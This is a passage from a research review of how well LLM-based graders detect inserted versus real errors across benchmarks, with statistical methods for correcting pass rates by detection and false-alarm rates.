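The 471-word prompt produced most of the gain in detection but often raised the false-alarm rate. In astrophysics, the three single models had false-alarm rates of 1% to 9% with the one-sentence prompt, 17% to 27% with the 471-word prompt, and 3% to 6% with the prompt of almost 6,000 words. In that field, going from 471 words to almost 6,000 therefore mainly made the models' reports more reliable. In machine learning, the two longer prompts had similar false-alarm rates, and the longest one modestly improved detection.

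With a 471-word prompt, GPT-5.5 found almost as many errors in both fields as Skepthical, a much more elaborate system, and the differences were not significant. Skepthical was better at finding citation and general errors in astrophysics, while GPT-5.5 was better at finding numerical and mathematical errors. Skepthical also had far lower false-alarm rates, at 3% and 4% compared with 17% and 21% for GPT-5.5.

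The false-alarm rates are less certain than the detection rates. The clean papers were ordinary preprints that no expert had vetted, so they contained faults of their own. Skepthical reported 106 faults in the 15 clean astrophysics papers. Only 3 were clearly false, and the rest were real or debatable. Language models made many of these judgments and often disagreed with one another, and no person checked their judgments. The researchers used Skepthical's own mathematics module to decide which mathematical objections were false, which could have made Skepthical look more reliable than it is.

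### Errors that undermine a paper's main claim

*FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) is a deliberately harder benchmark. It contains 713 altered copies of machine-learning papers that had passed peer review, each with one inserted error that invalidates an important claim. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 wrote the errors, and each model then tried to find its own. The researchers discarded errors that the model found or considered too easy, along with some that failed for technical reasons. This left 5% of GPT-5's errors and 32% of Gemini's, from which the researchers kept one per paper for each model.

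Five models then read the papers and listed up to ten suspicious passages, starting with the most serious. A model counted as finding the error if one of its passages matched the text that the error affected.

| Model | Found with 1 passage | Found with 3 passages | Found with 10 passages | Typical number listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9% | 19% | 39% | 9 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 6% | 16% | 35% | 9 |
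| Grok 4 | 9% | 16% | 23% | 4 to 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5% | 13% | 21% | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7% | 16% | 20% | 4 |

The models did about equally well when they could name up to three passages. When they could name up to ten, GPT-5 and DeepSeek did better than the others, largely because they used more of their guesses. The study didn't test the models on copies without inserted errors, so we can't tell how often they would have reported serious errors in sound papers. But someone checking the passages GPT-5 reported would read eight or nine per paper and still miss the inserted error more than half the time.

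The researchers deliberately removed the easy errors, so these rates don't show that models miss most serious errors in papers. If a model misses an error once, that is only weak evidence that it can't find it. GPT-5 missed all of its remaining errors during the filtering but found 31% of them in the main test. The prompt and file format had changed, and the scoring was more lenient, but chance probably played a part too.

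### Grading a record of work

A good final answer can hide a bad step in an AI agent's work. In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested 14 graders on the work of agents that search for information and write research reports. They inserted errors into the reports and into records of the agents' reasoning and tool use, which gave them 472 pairs, each with a sound version and a flawed one. A grader scored each version separately and counted as correct only if it gave the sound one a strictly higher score.

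The best grader scored the flawed version below the original for 46% of the reasoning errors, 55% of the tool-use errors and 48% of the errors in reports. These figures are not exactly detection rates, because a grader that gives random scores on a fine scale will score the flawed version lower about half the time, while one that often gives both versions the same score will do badly. We can't tell how much of the 46% to 55% reflects real detection without knowing how often the flawed version scored higher. Very low results are easier to interpret. Qwen3-32B's figure for reasoning errors was 0%, so it must have given the flawed version an equal or higher score every time.

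Graders did much better when they judged individual steps or passages instead of the whole record. For reasoning errors, Gemini 3.1 Pro's result rose from 24% to 55%, and GPT-5.4's from 37% to 56%. But this method gives the grader the altered step to judge. In ordinary use, nobody knows in advance which step is wrong, so a grader would have to judge every step and could raise a false alarm at each one. Judging the whole record still worked better for some faults, such as drifting away from the question.

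Rubrics had mixed effects here too. When judging reports passage by passage, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 57% of the time with a rubric and 23% without one. But a rubric lowered Qwen3-32B's result on individual reasoning steps from 34% to 21%. Wang and colleagues suggest that weaker models struggle to keep track of a long record and several criteria at once.

### A detection rate of 76% with no detection

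In a much simpler setting, *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) showed how misleading a detection rate can be. It used a simulated customer-support desk where a scripted agent looks up orders, issues refunds and replies to customers. A program inserted one fault at a time into correct runs, producing 300 faulty runs and 100 clean ones. In four of the six fault types, the agent made a mistake along the way, such as skipping an eligibility check, but sent the customer exactly the same reply as in the correct run.

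One grader, Qwen2.5 14B, was given only the customer's request and the final reply. For each of these four faults, it flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs with the fault. It can't have detected any of the faults, because the text it was given was identical to that from the corresponding clean run, so it was flagging some correct replies.

Subtracting the grader's overall false-alarm rate of 33% would not have revealed this. The grader flagged 13 of 17 clean full-price refunds but none of the 50 clean runs in which the agent passed a request to a colleague because the refund period had expired, the item was non-refundable or the order belonged to someone else. A fault that occurs mainly in refunds therefore appears to have a high detection rate. Mohammadi instead compares each faulty run with the clean run it came from:

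Paired difference = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean originals flagged

The difference is zero for the four faults that don't affect the reply. The same comparison would improve any test with inserted errors, because graders may be stricter on some questions than on others.

When the same model was given every step and told to check each one, it caught all 200 of these faults and raised no false alarms in the 100 clean runs. When it was given every step but told to judge only the reply, the paired difference was 69 points instead of 100. Its performance therefore depended on both the evidence and the instructions it was given.

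The step-by-step grader did poorly when the fault was in the reply itself. The program added one of four invented sentences, such as a claim that the agent had cancelled the customer's subscription, to otherwise correct replies. The grader flagged an apology offering a voucher all 8 times it appeared, but it flagged the other three sentences only once in 42 runs. In 11 of its 41 misses, the grader mentioned the invented sentence in its explanation and accepted it. The test used a small, older model and only four sentences, but larger models had similar trouble with misreported citations, which also require the grader to compare a plausible statement with evidence elsewhere.

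A still smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, had a detection rate of 99% but was useless as a grader because it flagged 397 of the 400 runs.

### When models insert, find and count the errors

Many of these tests are partly circular because one language model inserts the errors, another looks for them, and a third judges whether the second found them. In FBI, GPT-4-Turbo wrote the original answers, inserted the errors and served as a grader, although students checked the altered answers. A mistake or preference that the models share could affect every stage without anyone noticing.

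The measured detection rate can depend heavily on which model checks the reports against the known errors. In *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*, Zhang and Abernethy (2025) had models look for errors in 245 papers that their authors had withdrawn. Two models, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then compared the reports with the authors' explanations. o3's own reports identified the error in 80% of the papers according to Gemini, 50% according to o3, and 48% if both had to agree. Gemini was often too lenient. In one case, the authors had mentioned an error in equation 13, and the report described a missing factor in an unnumbered equation. Gemini's verdict was that this was "extremely likely" to be equation 13.

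Inserted errors make this decision easier because the researchers have an exact record of what changed. Zubeldia and colleagues took a majority vote of three models from different companies, which all agreed on 93.5% of the decisions in the first round. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then decided the uncertain cases again with access to the full paper, but this step added little independence because it was one of the original three models.

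Human checks suggest that the models still credit slightly too many detections. Zubeldia or a colleague reviewed 132 decisions on one astrophysics paper without seeing the models' verdicts, and agreed with 127. In the other five, the models had credited a detection that the reviewer rejected. The detection rate for that paper was 35% by the models' verdicts and 31% by the reviewer's. Xi and colleagues found a smaller difference in 253 decisions on which two human annotators agreed, with 68 detections credited by automatic scoring and 63 by the annotators. If the larger of these two errors were typical, the top score of 81% in the preprint study would be about 72%, though that estimate depends on one person's reading of one paper.

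Zubeldia and colleagues also checked for favouritism by comparing how often each deciding model credited reviewers from its own company with how often the other two models credited those same reviewers. On average, models credited their own company's reviewers slightly less, by 1.4 points in astrophysics and 0.2 in machine learning. This rules out substantial favouritism by individual companies' models, but not a preference that all three share.

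A model might also find its own inserted errors more easily, though the preprint study shows no sign of this. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the machine-learning errors but found only 11% of them with the one-sentence prompt. With the long instructions, it did 14 points better in machine learning than in astrophysics, where Claude had written the errors, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did 19 to 20 points better. Xi and colleagues were concerned that a model might find its own errors less easily, because they had discarded the ones it could find. When they ranked the five models without each model's results on its own errors, GPT-5 still came first.

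Experts can help make and check the flawed answers. For *Time to REFLECT*, two people with graduate-level training in language technology checked every pair. In *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), specialists examined flawed answers in several fields, some with inserted errors and others in which a model had argued for a wrong conclusion. For questions in physics, chemistry and biology, a model drafted the flawed solutions, and scientists, most of whom had PhDs, revised 165 of 198 to make the errors harder to spot or to correct other problems. For programming questions, the researchers kept an inserted bug only if it made the program fail a test, and programmers then checked the code again. On some of the resulting tasks, experts outperformed all five models tested, the newest from early 2025.

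Experts also sometimes disagree with the official answers and with each other. The medical questions in *FindTheFlaws* took clinicians a median of 29 minutes each, and they chose the official answer only 51% to 59% of the time. For 97 of the 319 questions, neither of the two clinicians chose it, so the researchers excluded those questions from their main results. In contract law, three attorneys assessed 268 sentences, and in 45 of them only one attorney saw a problem. Recchia and colleagues labelled those sentences ambiguous instead of counting them as sound or flawed.

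Mohammadi avoided circularity altogether by having a program insert the faults, but fixed rules can't produce every kind of mistake that experts make. When language models have to write the errors, using models from several companies reduces the risk that the result depends too heavily on the errors one model tends to write, though the test will still lack errors that none of those models would produce.

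## Do inserted errors predict how a grader handles real ones?

A test with inserted errors can identify the best grader even if it misjudges how many real errors each grader will catch. Suppose three graders catch 90%, 80% and 60% of the inserted errors, but only 50%, 40% and 20% of the mistakes that models make in ordinary use. The test would overstate each grader's catch rate by 40 percentage points, but someone using it to choose a grader would still pick the best one.

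Most studies that measure both find that graders catch fewer real errors than inserted ones. The evidence on ranking is more encouraging, but there is less of it.

### An old question in software testing

Software testers have long argued about whether mutants, the small artificial code changes used in mutation testing, can stand in for real bugs. *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018) summarises earlier work in which carefully selected mutants were a good guide to how well a set of tests would find real bugs, while bugs inserted by hand could make the same tests look worse than they were. Artificial errors are therefore not always easier to find than real ones.

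Much of the later debate is about whether mutants are coupled to real bugs, meaning that a test that exposes the mutant also tends to expose the bug. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021) analysed almost 15 million mutants, along with past fixes of serious bugs, and found evidence of coupling. Mutation testing would have shown the developers a mutant that none of their tests caught, and a new test for it could have prevented the bug. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) noted that nobody had systematically investigated coupling in deep-learning programs.

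These results only partly apply to graders. A mutant can be useful without looking like a real bug, because the developer responds by writing a permanent test, which may later catch quite different bugs in the same code. An automated grader assesses each answer from scratch and adds no such test, so what a mistake looks like can affect whether the grader catches it.

Kamoi, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses*, argued that artificial mistakes can't test error detection in realistic settings. Their benchmark, ReaLMistake, contains 900 answers by GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B in which experts marked the models' own mistakes. The newest GPT-4 version they tested caught 60% of GPT-4's flawed answers on the task where GPT-4 had to write a maths problem, 12% where it had to check a claim against evidence, and 13% where it had to decide whether a question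 could be answered. Experts who graded a smaller sample caught between 82% and 96%.

Those models are far behind current ones. Kamoi and colleagues also didn't insert errors into answers to the same tasks, so their results don't show how misleading an artificial test would have been.

### Real and inserted bugs in the same hardware designs

*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) made a more direct comparison. The benchmark uses short modules in Verilog, a language for describing chip circuits. Each of 114 specifications comes with one module that meets it and one that doesn't. In 97 pairs the faulty module is a language model's failed attempt, and in the other 17 an engineer inserted the fault by hand. Mahmud kept a pair only if the sound module passed its tests in simulation and the faulty one failed.

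Twelve models then acted as graders. Each saw a specification and one module at a time and judged, without running the module, whether it was correct. Together they rejected 325 of 1,368 sound modules and passed 59 of 1,368 faulty ones. Eleven of the twelve passed at most 3.5% of the faulty modules, but the share of sound modules they rejected ranged from 2% to 59%. GPT-4.1 caught 98% of the faulty modules and rejected 59% of the sound ones, while Claude Haiku 5.5 caught 96% and rejected only 2%.

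Some graders misapplied the rules of Verilog, some added requirements that weren't in the specification, and some marked legal syntax as wrong. All twelve rejected one correct module, but its specification contradicted the reference design, so those rejections are defensible.

For 42 of the designs, Mahmud also had a mutant, made by changing one element of the correct module, such as a comparison or a logical operator. Real and inserted bugs can therefore be compared in the same designs, with 504 verdicts on each kind of bug.

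| | Real bugs | Inserted bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty modules missed | 28 of 504 (5.6%) | 9 of 504 (1.8%) |
| Sound modules rejected | 22.0% | 20.6% |

The graders detected 98% of inserted bugs but only 94% of real ones. A chip designer who relied on the first figure would have three times as many undetected bugs as expected, 6% rather than 2%. The false-alarm rate hardly differed because both tests used the same bug-free modules.

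Ten of the twelve models missed more real bugs than inserted ones. Llama 3.3 70B, the weakest grader, made 9 of the 28 misses on real bugs and 4 of the 9 on inserted ones, but the gap remains without it. Mahmud reports that the difference is highly significant (p < 0.001). That calculation treats the 504 verdicts as independent, but they concern only 42 real bugs, and several models may have missed the same one. The evidence is therefore weaker than the p-value suggests.

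### Faulty test items and wrong reasons

Real errors need checking as carefully as inserted ones. Mahmud started with 120 pairs and later found six in which the supposedly faulty module's logic was correct. These modules had failed because of quirks in the simulation, such as an explicit delay that made a correct output arrive too late. A grader that correctly passed one of them was marked as having missed an error.

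The six pairs accounted for 59 of the original 118 misses. Most graders had seemed to miss 30% to 50% of the bugs written by one model, but all of those misses came from three of the six pairs.

Mahmud also examined the explanations behind all 1,309 correct rejections of faulty modules. Two language models compared each explanation with the actual defect, a third settled their disagreements, and a person checked the 50 explanations that the models had labelled as false claims. The grader had named the real defect in 1,234 cases (94%). Counting only those cases lowers the overall detection rate from 96% to 90%. The drop is much larger for Llama 3.3 70B, which rejected 74% of the faulty modules but named the real defect in only 41%. The 94% is approximate because both judging models rated explanations from their own company's models up to 9 points more favourably.

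In one case, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 rejected a module that reset at the wrong time, but both objected to a piece of valid syntax and neither mentioned the reset.

An experiment with the prompt suggests that other detections were lucky too. Under the standard prompt, graders gave their verdict before their reason. When Mahmud asked for the reason first and told the graders to trace the circuit's behaviour step by step, three models became 11 to 16 points more accurate. The order mattered more than the instruction to trace. Putting the reason first without that instruction raised their accuracy by 8 points on average, while adding the instruction but keeping the verdict first lowered it by 1 point.

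The improvement came from fewer false alarms, and two of the three models missed more bugs as a result. GPT-4.1's false-alarm rate fell from 59% to 19%, but the share of bugs it missed rose from 2% to 9%. It had probably caught some of the earlier bugs only because it rejected so many modules.

### Planted and actual mistakes in database answers

The gap is much larger in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, the study of database answers. The system it tested calculates a confidence score for each answer, then shows the answer, shows it with a warning, or withholds it. Fixed rules caught every planted error of four simple kinds, such as a query to a table that doesn't exist. Four other kinds needed a language model's judgment, and the system withheld 70% to 90% of the answers with those errors. But it withheld only 44% of the 410 wrong answers it had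 produced itself.

The system also withheld many sound answers, which makes the contrast even sharper.

| Kind of error | Wrong answers withheld | Sound answers withheld | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted: wrong time period | 90% | 42% | 48 points |
| Planted: intent of the question reversed | 75% | 33% | 42 points |
| Planted: wrong kind of total or average | 75% | 38% | 37 points |
| Planted: part of the question unanswered | 70% | 33% | 37 points |
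| Mistakes the system actually made | 44% | 36% | 8 points |

The system barely distinguished its own wrong answers from its right ones. The result was similar on a second set of questions, where the system withheld 55% of the wrong answers and 49% of the right ones.

One reason is that the researchers planted exactly the kinds of mistake the system's checks were designed to find. In ordinary use, the checks that best indicated a wrong answer each flagged 5.5% of answers or fewer. Many real mistakes are more like one the researchers describe, in which a user asks how many sites in one state hold a certain chemical. The system counts the rows that name the state in the location column and answers 2, but the true answer is 213, because the organisation stopped filling in that column years ago and now records the state in the site's code. The query runs and counts the matching rows correctly,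 so a grader can't find the mistake without knowing how the organisation keeps its records.

The 44% is uncertain because a language model decided which answers were wrong. When the researchers repeated the labelling with a rebuilt version of the prompt, 114 answers changed from wrong to right and 18 changed the other way. But labelling errors probably don't explain the gap. If the 114 answers were right, and the system withheld them as often as other right answers, it would still have withheld only about 47% of the remaining wrong ones.

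### Why real errors are harder to catch

Inserted errors may be easier to catch than real ones because they often fit their surroundings badly. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tested systems that review scientific papers, and every system did worse on real mistakes than on contradictions that a language model had inserted. People who read 50 of the inserted contradictions judged that 34% didn't fit coherently with the surrounding sentences. Mahmud suggests a similar explanation for the hardware results: a mutant changes one visible symbol in a good module, whereas a model's own bug sits in code that the model generated to look right.

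In the example of Abigail's lease, someone inserting an error might change "nine months" to "eight months" and update the later figures to match. But someone who really believed eight months had passed might list them as May to December and explain that April doesn't count because the lease began that month. The explanation is wrong, but it gives a grader a reason to accept the figure.

Real errors fall where models tend to go wrong, and a grader trained on similar text may share the misconception behind them. Such a grader may still catch inserted errors, which can fall anywhere in an answer, including places where no model would go wrong.

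Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, found signs that a model can recognise inserted errors yet miss its own. To teach small models to notice their own mistakes, they trained them on multiplication problems and small Sudoku puzzles with inserted errors designed to imitate the models' own. In multiplication, 99% of a Gemma model's own errors exactly matched one of 10,000 errors that the researchers' program generated for the same step. After training, the model recognised 83% of inserted errors but only 20% of the errors it made itself when trained without inserted ones. On Sudoku, a Qwen model recognised 94% of inserted errors but only 8% of its own.

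The inserted errors therefore had the same form as natural ones but occurred in different circumstances. When a model recognised a natural error but failed to correct it, it often repeated the original wrong step, apparently because it still gave that step the highest probability. The models were very small and the tasks simple, so the results can't be used to estimate how often a current grader would miss a real error. They do show that copying the form of real errors may not be enough.

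Tests also usually insert one error per answer, but *OptArgus* (2026), a study of mathematical models for planning problems, notes that a real answer can contain several errors that affect one another. An answer with several errors is easier to reject, because any one of them is reason enough, but listing them all is harder. In *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026), graders found most of the false findings inserted into radiology reports, but undercounted missing findings when a report had more than one. In reports where experts had marked the errors, most graders counted too many if there were fewer than six and too few if there were more.

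The gap between inserted and real errors isn't inevitable. *HalluPeer* (2026) trained models to spot false statements in peer reviews of scientific papers, using only inserted examples, then tested them on 1,161 real reviews in which people had found 20 false statements. One trained model caught all 20, though with so few cases its true detection rate could be as low as 83%. It also wrongly flagged roughly 250 sound reviews, a false-alarm rate of 22%. Even so, training on inserted errors clearly helped it detect real ones.

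### Can inserted errors show which grader is best?

*SANE* (Ludwick and Hsiao, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that inserted errors can predict how a grader handles real ones. In its method, an AI agent reads a description of what a grader is supposed to measure, lists the abilities this requires, and writes a set of changes to test each one. Every change comes with an expected effect on the score. For example, adding a belittling sentence to a neutral text should not lower its score for toxicity. Other changes are harmless and should not affect the score. Three runs of a second model then vote on whether each change suits the grader and whether the altered text contains it.

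Ludwick and Hsiao checked the rankings for one criterion, whether a summary is faithful to its source. Eleven models graded both the program's altered summaries and 777 summaries that people had labelled. The rank correlation between the two sets of results was 0.85. For the Judge Reliability Harness, RAND's program with a fixed list of changes, it was only 0.10.

Both figures are imprecise because they are based on only 11 models. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.5 to 0.96 for SANE and −0.5 to 0.7 for the harness. The harness supplied only 55 valid test cases, compared with SANE's 165, which would make its ranking noisier. Good and bad graders alike also passed most of the harness's tests, and a test that nearly every grader passes can't rank them, however realistic its errors are. SANE's pass rates were spread almost three times as widely.

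The study supports using inserted errors only to rank graders. SANE's pass rate combines several kinds of test, and the researchers used a different statistic to measure performance on the human-labelled summaries, so the two results can't be compared as detection rates.

*Breaking Models to Test the Judge* (Delcourt, Ben Chaaben et al., 2026) compared inserted defects with expert judgment in software design. The study used class diagrams, which show the main concepts in a system, such as a library, its books and its borrowers, and how they relate. The team inserted 547 defects, for example by removing a concept or reversing a relationship. Six graders, one for each combination of three models and two prompts, then listed the faults they found in each diagram.

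The graders also reviewed ten unaltered diagrams and reported 428 faults, and experts judged whether each fault was real. The experts initially agreed on only 65% of them (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.32), so another annotator settled the disagreements.

| | Inserted defects caught | Reported faults that were real |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 87.1% | 63.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 86.6% | 35.5% |
| Gemma 4, a small model | 73.4% | 31.6% |
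| More detailed prompt | 87.0% | 48.6% |
| Less detailed prompt | 77.7% | 26.9% |

Both methods favoured the same model and the same prompt. They ranked 11 of the 15 pairs of graders in the same order, and the correlation between their results was 0.62. This is weak evidence, because two random rankings of six graders would agree on at least 11 pairs about 14% of the time.

The inserted defects also barely separated GPT-5.3-Codex from GPT-5-mini, which was half a point behind, but the experts' judgments put the two 28 points apart. GPT-5-mini reported many faults that weren't real, which also gave it more chances to name the inserted one. Some of the disagreement between the two measures therefore comes from false alarms, which clean controls would have helped to measure. The experts judged only the faults the graders reported, so this part of the study can't show how many real faults each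 grader missed.

In Mahmud's results for the 42 shared hardware designs, the twelve graders rank in nearly the same order by overall accuracy with real bugs as with inserted ones (rank correlation about 0.95). But most of their mistakes were false alarms on sound modules, and both tests used the same sound modules. For missed bugs alone, the correlation is only about 0.2. Eleven of the twelve graders missed three or fewer of the 42 real bugs, so their order was largely due to chance. A test can show which grader is best at catching errors only if the errors are realistic and the graders miss enough of them.

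### Making inserted errors more realistic

The best starting point for inserted errors is a collection of natural errors from the same kind of task, because the mix of errors matters as well as how convincing each one is. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), a model wrote faulty programs in the style of students. Human annotators took 84% of them for students' work and rated their errors as more plausible than real ones. But wrong conditions and wrong boundaries made up 68% of the model's errors, while 28% of the real students' errors fitted none of the study's named categories. A grader could do well on the model's errors and still struggle with students' errors that are harder to classify.

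Test designers can also give less weight to kinds of error that nearly every grader catches. In the class diagrams, graders caught 98% of properties borrowed from an unrelated subject but only 62% of missing properties. In Mahmud's full set of 50 mutants, six of the ten misses were on mutants that swapped the two outcomes of a condition. The graders missed 5% of these mutants, close to the rate for real bugs, and none of the mutants with a swapped logical operator.

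Asking a model for a natural-looking mistake is less dependable. Wu and colleagues tried this in early experiments, but the model often wrote that it was making a mistake or made an implausible one. It may work better to give a model the wrong step without identifying it as wrong and have it finish the answer. The model would then justify the mistake as its own, though an expert would have to check that it hadn't corrected the mistake later in the answer.

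Another approach is to create conditions that lead models to make their own errors. *Mycelium* (2026), which reviews tests for false statements by language models, calls these errors semi-natural. Kamoi and colleagues did this for one of their tasks by planting false details in questions. A model that overlooked the false detail then made a mistake and supplied its own reasoning for it. On that task, 62% of GPT-4's answers contained errors. This approach takes a lot of expert time, because nobody knows in advance where the errors will be. Experts spent about six minutes on each answer in the benchmark, and answers in medicine or law would probably take longer.

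Delcourt and colleagues suggest inserting several defects into the same diagram, some subtle and some obvious, so that they interact as real ones do. The test would then need to record each defect separately. Otherwise, a grader that found only the obvious ones would get credit for all of them.

Even a carefully designed test should include some real errors, so that researchers can measure the gap between detection rates for inserted and real errors instead of assuming it is small. The database study recommends reporting both rates side by side. About 80 errors of each kind would usually be enough to detect a drop from 80% to 60%, but detecting a gap as small as the one in the hardware study would take several hundred.

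## What do the detection rates say about the scores a grader gives?

Suppose a grader catches 150 of 200 inserted errors and flags 20 of 200 clean controls. Its detection rate is 75% (95% confidence interval about 69% to 81%), and its false-alarm rate is 10% (about 7% to 15%). The grader then passes 60% of a new model's answers. If both rates hold for those answers, about 54% of all the model's answers are sound. If the grader catches half of the model's natural errors and its false-alarm rate stays at 10%, 25% are sound.

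### One number from two rates

Judging a grader requires both its detection rate and its false-alarm rate. Youden's J combines them by subtracting the false-alarm rate from the detection rate, which here gives 0.75 − 0.10 = 0.65. J is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that ignores the answer, whether it rejects all answers, none or a random half.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend choosing graders by J, the catch rate minus the false-flag rate, because unlike accuracy or kappa it doesn't depend on how many of the test answers are flawed. In one example, 8.3% of 1,000 responses broke safety rules. Grader A caught 76% of these and falsely flagged 15% of the rest, while grader B caught 57% and falsely flagged 8%. B has the higher accuracy (90% against 85%), but A has the higher J (0.61 against 0.49). In 75% of 100,000 simulations, the grader with the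 highest J was also the one that best ranked five models, compared with 68% for the grader with the highest accuracy.

J weights the two rates equally, which suits ranking models but not every other use. A grader with rates of 90% and 25% also has a J of 0.65, but it rejects sound answers far more often.

### Correcting the pass rate

The grader passes two kinds of answer: sound ones that it doesn't falsely flag, and flawed ones that it misses. If *s* is the share of answers that are sound, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share it passes is

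*p* = *s*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *s*)(1 − *d*)

Collecting the terms in *s* gives *p* = (1 − *d*) + *s*(*d* − *f*), and therefore

*s* = (*p* − (1 − *d*)) / (*d* − *f*)

In the example, *s* = (0.60 − 0.25)/0.65, or 54%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapted it to automated graders. The correction for experts' misses is the same formula, written for flawed answers instead of sound ones.

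The result depends heavily on the detection rate. Graders usually catch fewer natural errors than inserted ones, so the table repeats the calculation with lower detection rates, keeping the pass rate at 60% and the false-alarm rate at 10%.

| Detection rate for the model's own errors | Estimated share of sound answers |
|---|---|
| 90% | 63% |
| 75% | 54% |
| 60% | 40% |
| 50% | 25% |

An uncorrected pass rate can be too high or too low. For the grader in the example, missed flaws and false alarms cancel out when 71% of the answers are sound. The pass rate is too high if fewer are sound and too low if more are. If 90% are sound, for example, the grader passes only 83.5% of all answers.

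The formula can also give an impossible result. With these rates, the grader should pass between 25% and 90% of any model's answers. If it passes 95%, the formula gives 108% as the share of sound answers. A result that far out of range suggests that the grader grades this model's answers differently from the test copies.

### When few answers are flawed

Suppose the same grader checks 1,000 answers, of which 100 are flawed. It catches 75 of the flawed answers and falsely flags 90 of the 900 sound ones, so 45% of the 165 answers it flags are flawed. If 500 of the 1,000 were flawed, it would flag 425 answers and be right about 88% of them. The grader is equally good in both cases, so the share of its flags that are right is a poor measure of the grader unless we also know the share of answers that are flawed.

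The other grader with a J of 0.65 would flag 315 of the first 1,000 answers. It would miss 10 flaws instead of 25, but experts would have to read 150 more flagged answers to find the other 15. The extra reading might be worthwhile for treatment plans but not for homework.

Passed answers need checking too. The first grader passes 835 answers, and 25 of them (3%) are flawed, so experts who review only the flagged answers will miss a quarter of all the flaws. An estimate of the overall error rate needs a sample of both passed and flagged answers, or at least a stated assumption about the group that nobody checked. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) used a stated assumption for a medical benchmark in which 286 of 1,047 items were suspect. From a sample that physicians judged, the study estimated that between 48% and 99% of the original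 reference answers to the suspect items were wrong. Even if every other reference answer was right, the error rate for the whole benchmark would be between 13% and 27%.

### How large the test has to be

A grader that catches all 30 inserted errors in a test could still have a true miss rate of nearly 10%, because a grader that misses one error in ten has about a 4% chance of catching all 30. After *n* errors without a miss, the upper 95% limit on the miss rate is about 3/*n*. Showing that a grader misses fewer than 1% of errors therefore takes about 300 inserted errors, with none missed.

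These figures assume that every inserted error is an independent trial, which isn't true of several errors in copies of one base answer. A grader that doesn't know the lease standard may miss every error inserted into Abigail's accounts. A grader that objects to something in the original may likewise flag every copy. With *m* copies per base answer and a correlation of ρ between verdicts on copies of the same answer, *n* copies are worth only about

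*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. If the 200 errors sit in 40 base answers, five to each, and ρ is 0.3, they are worth about 91. The interval for the detection rate then widens from 69–81% to about 66–84%. Grading one clean control five times doesn't make it five controls either. A general way to calculate the interval is to resample whole base answers, each with all its copies, and recalculate the rate many times.

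The corrected score is less certain than either rate because it is calculated from both rates and the pass rate, which are all uncertain. Lee and colleagues give a formula for its interval. If the 60% pass rate comes from 1,000 answers, the formula puts the share of sound answers between about 47% and 61%. Without accounting for the grader's mistakes, the interval would be 57% to 63%, which does not include the best estimate of 54%. Even if the grader checked a million answers, the margin would still be more than 5 points either way, because the rest of the uncertainty comes from the 400 test copies.

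Even the wider interval covers only chance variation. Natural errors may also be harder to catch than inserted ones, which could lower the estimate to 40% or 25%.

The best mix of inserted errors and clean controls depends on how often the grader passes answers. An approximate rule from the same paper gives a roughly even split for the example. If the grader passed 80% of answers, about 110 inserted errors and 290 controls would give a narrower interval than an even split, because most answers would be sound and the false-alarm rate would matter more.

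Experts could instead spend their time grading the model's answers directly. If they graded 400 of them, the margin would be about 5 points, compared with 7 for the corrected score, and nobody would have to assume that inserted errors resemble natural ones. Lee and colleagues calculate that if a grader is equally accurate on sound and flawed answers, it has to be right on at least 85% of each for the correction to do better than direct grading with the same number of expert labels. None of the seven graders they tested on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

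A test with inserted errors can still save work in the long run, because one set of copies can be used for many models if the grader's two rates are the same for all of them.

### Comparing two models

If the grader's rates are the same for both models, the measured gap between their scores is the true gap multiplied by J. In the example, a true gap of 10 points appears as 6.5 points, and dividing by J recovers the true gap.

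If the detection rates differ between models, the grader can give different scores to equally good models. Suppose 54% of the answers from each of two models are sound, but the grader catches 75% of the first model's errors and only 65% of the second's, perhaps because the second writes more convincingly. It passes 60% of the first model's answers and 65% of the second's. Correcting both scores with the first model's rates gives 54% for the first and 61% for the second. The false gap grows from about 5 points to 7 because the correction divides it by J.

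*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a severe case of this. Two graders marked Gemma 3 12B's and Qwen 2.5 7B's answers to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's. The table shows each method's estimate of this gap, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Method | Mistral Large as grader | Gemma 4 31B as grader |
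|---|---|---|
| No correction | −13 (−17 to −8) | −12 (−17 to −6) |
| Correction with the same rates for both models | −33 (−49 to −19) | −22 (−34 to −12) |
| Correction with separate rates | 0 (−64 to +53) | −7 (−64 to +35) |

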